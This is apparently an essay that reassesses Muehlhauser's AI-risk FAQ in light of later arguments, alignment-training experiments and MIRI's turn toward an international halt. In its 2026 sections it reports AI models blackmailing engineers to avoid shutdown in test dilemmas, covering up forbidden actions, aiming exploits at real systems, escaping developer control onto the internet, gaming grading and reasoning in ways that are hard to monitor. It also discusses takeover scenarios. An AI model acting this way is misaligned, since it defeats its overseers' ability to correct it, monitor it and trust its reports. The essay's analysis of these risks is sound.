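Even if programmers could state human values perfectly, they would still need a way to build them into an AI. In answer 4.8, Muehlhauser points out that many AI designs, including neural networks and reinforcement learning, have no "slot" for a goal. A programmer can write into a chess program what counts as winning, but a neural network consists of numbers that training has adjusted, and nobody can point to the ones that hold its goal. Muehlhauser considers it "perhaps the primary difficulty" to build an AI that has a chosen goal at all and keeps it while rewriting itself. Companies now build their leading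 models from neural networks and train them partly by reinforcement, so answer 4.8 applies to those models more directly than the answers about rules and pleasure do.

### Does the machine need goals?

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, questioned whether an advanced AI would have to pursue goals at all. A LessWrong user reposted this part of his critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows you the best one. He calls this kind of software a "tool" because it calculates the best action and explains it to the user, whereas an "agent" would carry the action out. Karnofsky stresses that a tool differs from a boxed AI, which has goals and which people try to restrain, because a tool has no goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. He complains that Omohundro's paper defines AI as something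 with goals. The FAQ has a similar gap, because Muehlhauser discusses a question-answering machine only as something to confine.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman) answers that tools are harder to make safe than they sound. Someone has to define mathematically what counts as a good explanation, and a machine that chooses its words for their effect on the user is already influencing the world. In an example he borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the machine accurately reports that death is certain. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Users would also often be unable to check the advice. If a machine says that a DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, no human can work out whether the protein will fold as predicted.

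Yudkowsky also disputes that software is naturally a tool. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place their own orders because asking a person each time would be impractical. He accepts that a planner that never modified itself would save its designers some of the work, but not most of it.

Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool could do harm without wanting to, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's main point, because it doesn't show that a tool would seek power. Yudkowsky was right, however, that developers would build agents. AI companies now sell models that act as agents, and Anthropic found that safety training designed for conversation didn't fully prepare its models for that work.

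### Understanding and caring

A different objection is that a superintelligence would be too clever to misunderstand us. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, names the FAQ and quotes its passage about people in jars. He asks how a machine could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still believe that benevolence means rewiring people against their will, when we would question the sanity of a person who proposed that.

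The version he quotes describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence towards humanity", where the FAQ now has "superficially benevolent motivations". The change removes the contradiction he complained about, though it isn't clear that Muehlhauser made it for that reason.

Loosemore blames what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Under this doctrine, a superintelligence would know that its reasoning can go wrong, yet ignore that possibility when its programmers protested. He thinks such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He expects workable minds to weigh many weak constraints at once, as human brains do, so that no single badly worded goal could control their behavior.

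Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He argued that a superintelligence might understand what its makers meant without caring about it. Its makers could try to build in an instruction to do what they mean, but they would have to write that instruction before the superintelligence existed to interpret it. A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* made the same point in Loosemore's terms: a machine can accept that its beliefs may be wrong without ever doubting its goal. If its goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a sample, telling it that you wanted something else doesn't show that it has made a mistake.

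Loosemore's contradiction therefore arises only if the machine treats its goal as a guess about what people want. His argument would be strong if designers could build it that way. Bensinger shows that a machine won't do this just because it is intelligent, but he doesn't show that designers can't build one that does.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) revisits the argument in light of language models. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but argues that MIRI expected it to be hard to specify human values in a usable form and to make an AI pursue them. Because GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and would give its judgment when asked, he concludes that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had thought.

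Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected it to be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was getting those values into its preferences. One commenter summarized Barnett's position as the claim that a very short program could now define human values by calling GPT and asking it what's good. Another answered that a program could just as easily phone a random person and ask. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning.

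Muehlhauser describes both problems in the FAQ. He writes that philosophers and scientists have failed for centuries to explain what "maximize human happiness" means, let alone put it into a form that programmers could use. Barnett thinks GPT-4 largely solved this problem. But in answer 4.8 Muehlhauser writes that stating the goal wouldn't be enough, and that making an AI pursue it is perhaps harder. Barnett's argument therefore weakens much of the FAQ's case against learning from examples, but it doesn't weaken answer 4.8.

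### Trained values in 2026

*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* also argues that GPT-4 probably behaved well because its alignment training had generalised, as moral education does in a person. Barnett admits that this doesn't prove that alignment training would generalise in smarter machines. Later experiments show that how well it generalises depends heavily on the training.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations, its average rate of misconduct across three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also showed the AI explaining its values, and to about 1% with more of these examples. A dataset one twenty-eighth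 as large worked equally well, although the AI in it only advised users about their dilemmas and faced none itself.

The advice also improved behaviour in a broader assessment, where training on lookalike dilemmas helped less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. It had the same weakness as the program in the tank story. The advice results count against Muehlhauser's pessimism about learning from examples, but they support his view that a machine needs more than the surface features of each case.

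Muehlhauser expected machines to protect themselves because survival helps with almost any goal. Kutasov and colleagues instead think their model resorted to blackmail because it fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave, since its safety training had included almost no work with tools. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

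Researchers still disagree, even within Anthropic, about how far such gains extend. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training fixes for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, and Muehlhauser was most worried about failures that tests would miss.

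Some misconduct has already happened outside tests. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Such behaviour may become harder to catch, since newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

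An attempted cover-up is much less extreme than Muehlhauser's scenario of a machine that fakes benevolence until it is strong enough to take over. But it lends some support to his warning about testing, because a model that hides what it has done can appear well-behaved.

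## What do MIRI, Muehlhauser and the wider field hold now?

Muehlhauser's remedy in the FAQ is for someone to work out how to build Friendly AI before an intelligence explosion begins. In his last answer, he lists the people working on it: the Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and "a few other researchers" such as David Chalmers. He mentions governments as buyers of military robots and as a possible totalitarian regime that might hold the technology back, but he doesn't ask them to do anything. He warns that economic and military competition could tempt designers to rely on other ways of controlling badly motivated AIs until they took "one risk too many", but he doesn't suggest a way to reduce that competition.

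MIRI has since lost faith in this remedy, though it still holds most of the FAQ's beliefs about the danger.

### The research years

After 2013, MIRI tried to do the research itself. It explained its plan to three sceptics in *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, which Open Philanthropy published in January 2014: Holden Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Yudkowsky told them that civilization wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Muehlhauser's reasons were more varied. He expected that trying to build safe systems would teach him things about strategy that he couldn't learn "from a philosopher's chair", and he found that mathematics attracted more capable people and more interest from academics.

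The main disagreement was about when to add safety. Yudkowsky thought that designers might reuse parts of an ordinary AI, such as its vision system, but that they probably couldn't make a finished system friendly afterwards. Steinhardt thought that the more safety research was done, the later designers could add safety. Yudkowsky also doubted that testing could show a system was safe. After 1,000 successful trials, he would trust the next one if it took place under the same conditions, but a superintelligence would face conditions that none of the trials had covered. This is a sharper version of Muehlhauser's objection to teaching a machine morality from today's cases. AI companies, including Amodei's, have since trained large general models first and then adjusted their behaviour, which is the approach Yudkowsky had warned against.

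By September 2016, MIRI had a second FAQ, written by Rob Bensinger. He reused one of Muehlhauser's sentences, about machines that already outperform people at chess and at detecting underwater mines, but most of the FAQ is about open technical problems. MIRI had two research agendas by then. "Agent foundations" covered the theory of how a highly capable machine could reliably pursue a fixed goal, and a newer agenda covered machine-learning systems.

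Bensinger's example of the first is a machine that should make as many diamonds as possible. If its theory of physics turned out to be wrong, it would need a way to tell what counted as a diamond in the new theory. Nobody knew how to write such a goal, even for a machine with unlimited computing power. The example builds on Muehlhauser's point that many AI designs have no "slot" for a goal, but it leaves out human values, which isolates the difficulty of giving a machine any goal. Bensinger does not mention Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the FAQ's most ambitious proposal.

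MIRI saw less urgency then. Most of its researchers roughly agreed with a survey in which leading AI scientists gave a 10% chance that machines would match people in most professions by 2023 and a 50% chance by 2048, but they thought it could take until well after 2080. They still held the FAQ's view that AI would overtake people soon after matching them.

### From research to politics

According to MIRI's own history, its leaders became more concerned in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they added engineering-heavy research to its mathematical work. By 2020 they doubted that either kind of research would succeed in time, and started "chasing what scraps of hope remained".

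Yudkowsky set out the reasons in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that people must align the first dangerous system on the first serious try, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. He also argued that training a system towards a goal doesn't ensure that it will adopt that goal. And because other developers would soon catch up, the first to succeed would have to use their system to do something drastic enough to stop the rest. He considered CEV far too ambitious for a first attempt, and said he would accept a system that did the drastic task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people. Muehlhauser had called giving an AI a stable goal "perhaps the primary difficulty", and Yudkowsky now expected people to fail at it.

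In 2023, after ChatGPT had made extinction a subject of public debate, MIRI turned to public outreach, reversing its 2013 judgment that outreach was a poor use of its effort. *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* explained that technical research was no longer its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. According to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI aimed to get the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide, and believed that "nothing less" would work.

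A halt would also give people time to become smarter. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability, according to a footnote quoted in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading brains, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Muehlhauser discussed the same technologies in the FAQ, but mainly because they might bring an intelligence explosion sooner.

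### The case for a halt

MIRI's closest current equivalent to the FAQ is *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a long introduction reposted to LessWrong. Its first four claims are familiar: AI won't stop at human level, a superintelligence will probably pursue goals, the goals will probably be wrong, and building such a machine would be lethal. Muehlhauser mostly wrote that things "could" go wrong, whereas *The Problem* calls extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods.

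They also have better evidence that machines can pass quickly through the human range. In the board game Go, AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so its history is a weak guide to how fast AI will improve at research.

Their fifth claim, that a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent the catastrophe, has no counterpart in the FAQ. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case in their September 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an interview from the same month, Bateman and Soares (2025) discussed how the United States, China and other countries could act together to stop superintelligence.

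MIRI's governance researchers had already compared four futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). In the first, the United States races ahead with a national project; in the second, governments regulate AI lightly; and in the third, rival states deter each other by threatening sabotage. The researchers preferred the fourth, in which governments build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt AI development, and then use it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) points out that countries could agree to build the switch without agreeing that a halt is needed, because, for example, the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism. A disaster could later persuade governments to use the switch.

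In the FAQ, Muehlhauser argued against boxes partly because he expected "even independent programmers" to build superintelligences of their own. That expectation is also a problem for anyone who wants a halt, because stopping the large companies would only postpone superintelligence if a few people with ordinary computers could build it.

MIRI's answer depends on hardware. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 used. It would also supervise any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Limits on hardware would be easier to enforce than limits on programmers, because few companies can make such chips and inspectors can find data centres more easily. This approach is good as long as frontier training needs enormous computing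 power. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less, so the limits would have to tighten over time, and the draft also restricts some research. MIRI wants the halt to last until someone solves alignment, which could take decades, and governments have so far shown too little will to begin one.

### MIRI in late 2026

MIRI's position has changed little since the book, but it now expects less time. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade and thinks there is a better than even chance that humanity has fewer than ten years left. Muehlhauser gave no probability of catastrophe in the FAQ.

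Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, marked the book's first anniversary by reviewing a year in which AI agents got out of OpenAI's control onto the internet and began breaking into other companies' systems. The FAQ lists hacking into networks to gain computing power among the things a superintelligence might do. These agents were much weaker than a superintelligence, so the incidents support Muehlhauser's expectation about behaviour but don't show that a superintelligence would win.

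MIRI staff warn in one of their latest memos that AI agents will probably soon be able to sustain themselves outside human control, after which nobody could simply switch them off. This extends the FAQ's argument against confining AI in a box and gives MIRI a reason to want the international off switch soon. Another memo collects Chinese statements in favour of cooperation on AI, in reply to people who think China would never agree.

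According to rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, MIRI also began an advertising campaign in November with a video meant for cinemas. rcc complains that neither the video nor its website defines superintelligence, and that the video doesn't explain why superintelligence would threaten anyone. A commenter replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill everyone. Most of Muehlhauser's readers in 2011 didn't, so he began with definitions. The video may reach far more people than the FAQ did, but the FAQ offers arguments that readers can dispute.

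### Muehlhauser after MIRI

Muehlhauser left MIRI in 2015 for GiveWell, where he worked on the project that became Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky, who had criticised the Institute three years earlier. Some of Muehlhauser's first research there was on forecasting. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), he examined the early optimism about AI and guessed, without much confidence, that he would have found Hubert Dreyfus's critique persuasive at the time. This is much more generous than the FAQ, where he had dealt with Dreyfus in a sentence, but the two judgments are compatible, since Dreyfus could be right about the AI of the 1960s and wrong about what machines can ever do.

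In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts are over ten or more years. He found it hard to learn much because most old forecasts were too vague to check and few came with probabilities. Several of the predictions he collected for the FAQ have the same faults.

He later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, which covers the laws, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that it was hard to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. By 2023 he had some to suggest. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) includes licences for frontier models and large computing clusters, tracking of advanced chips, tests by independent evaluators, and clearer liability when AI does harm.

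Muehlhauser's last idea is a way to quickly shut down large clusters and training runs, which resembles the off switch that MIRI proposed two years later. But he was writing about American policy and didn't call for a worldwide halt. He described the ideas as tentative and personal, so they are evidence of what he favoured in 2023, but not of how likely he now thinks a catastrophe is.

### The wider field

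Many researchers accept the possibility of an intelligence explosion but think the FAQ leaves out much of the danger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research nonprofit Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. They take misalignment seriously, but they also worry about new weapons, a scramble for resources in space, the treatment of digital minds, and small groups using AI to seize power.

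Power grabs are the hardest of these to fit into the FAQ. Muehlhauser defines Friendly AI as AI that is good for humanity, a definition that hardly covers a machine that faithfully serves a dictator. He also hopes that a well-motivated superintelligence could solve humanity's other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems to later AI systems, but they say other problems will require decisions before those systems are available, and some of those decisions will be hard to reverse.

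A second group shares much of MIRI's fear but would accept a slowdown. Under a plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would verify each other's restraint while companies in several countries continued slowly towards superintelligence. One of its advocates, Larsen, wants the work spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. *The current bottleneck is political will* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if only ten or so people in each company work on safety measures, and about 7% under a strong international agreement with a slowdown. He has since estimated a smaller reduction in risk. These are one researcher's guesses, but MIRI would reject even the broad pattern, because it doesn't think careful work during a slowdown would make superintelligence safe.

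Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, mostly agrees with MIRI about the danger but agrees less about how it would arise. Forbes Australia (November 2026), in "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...", quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. This fits well with Muehlhauser's warnings about literal-minded machines and faked benevolence.

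Christiano disagrees with the FAQ about the intelligence explosion. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to "AGI Ruin", he wrote that the point at which an AI can improve itself isn't a crucial threshold. He expected AI to speed up research gradually, as more human researchers would, and to help with alignment before it became capable of taking over. His warning therefore doesn't depend on a sudden leap, and three years may be fast enough without one.

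Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are further from the FAQ in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine when the effects arrive. That conflicts with Muehlhauser's claim that great intelligence brings great power faster than people can respond. In his scenario, the machine wouldn't depend on institutions adopting it, because it would take the computers it needed.

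They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient. Narayanan and Kapoor had already preferred this to restricting the technology in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that knowledge of how to build powerful AI is already too widespread for restrictions to hold, and that relying on a few closely controlled developers would leave society more fragile if the controls failed. Muehlhauser had also expected that too many people would be building AI for anyone to contain them. He concluded that the machines themselves had to be safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want defences that would still work if some machines were unsafe.
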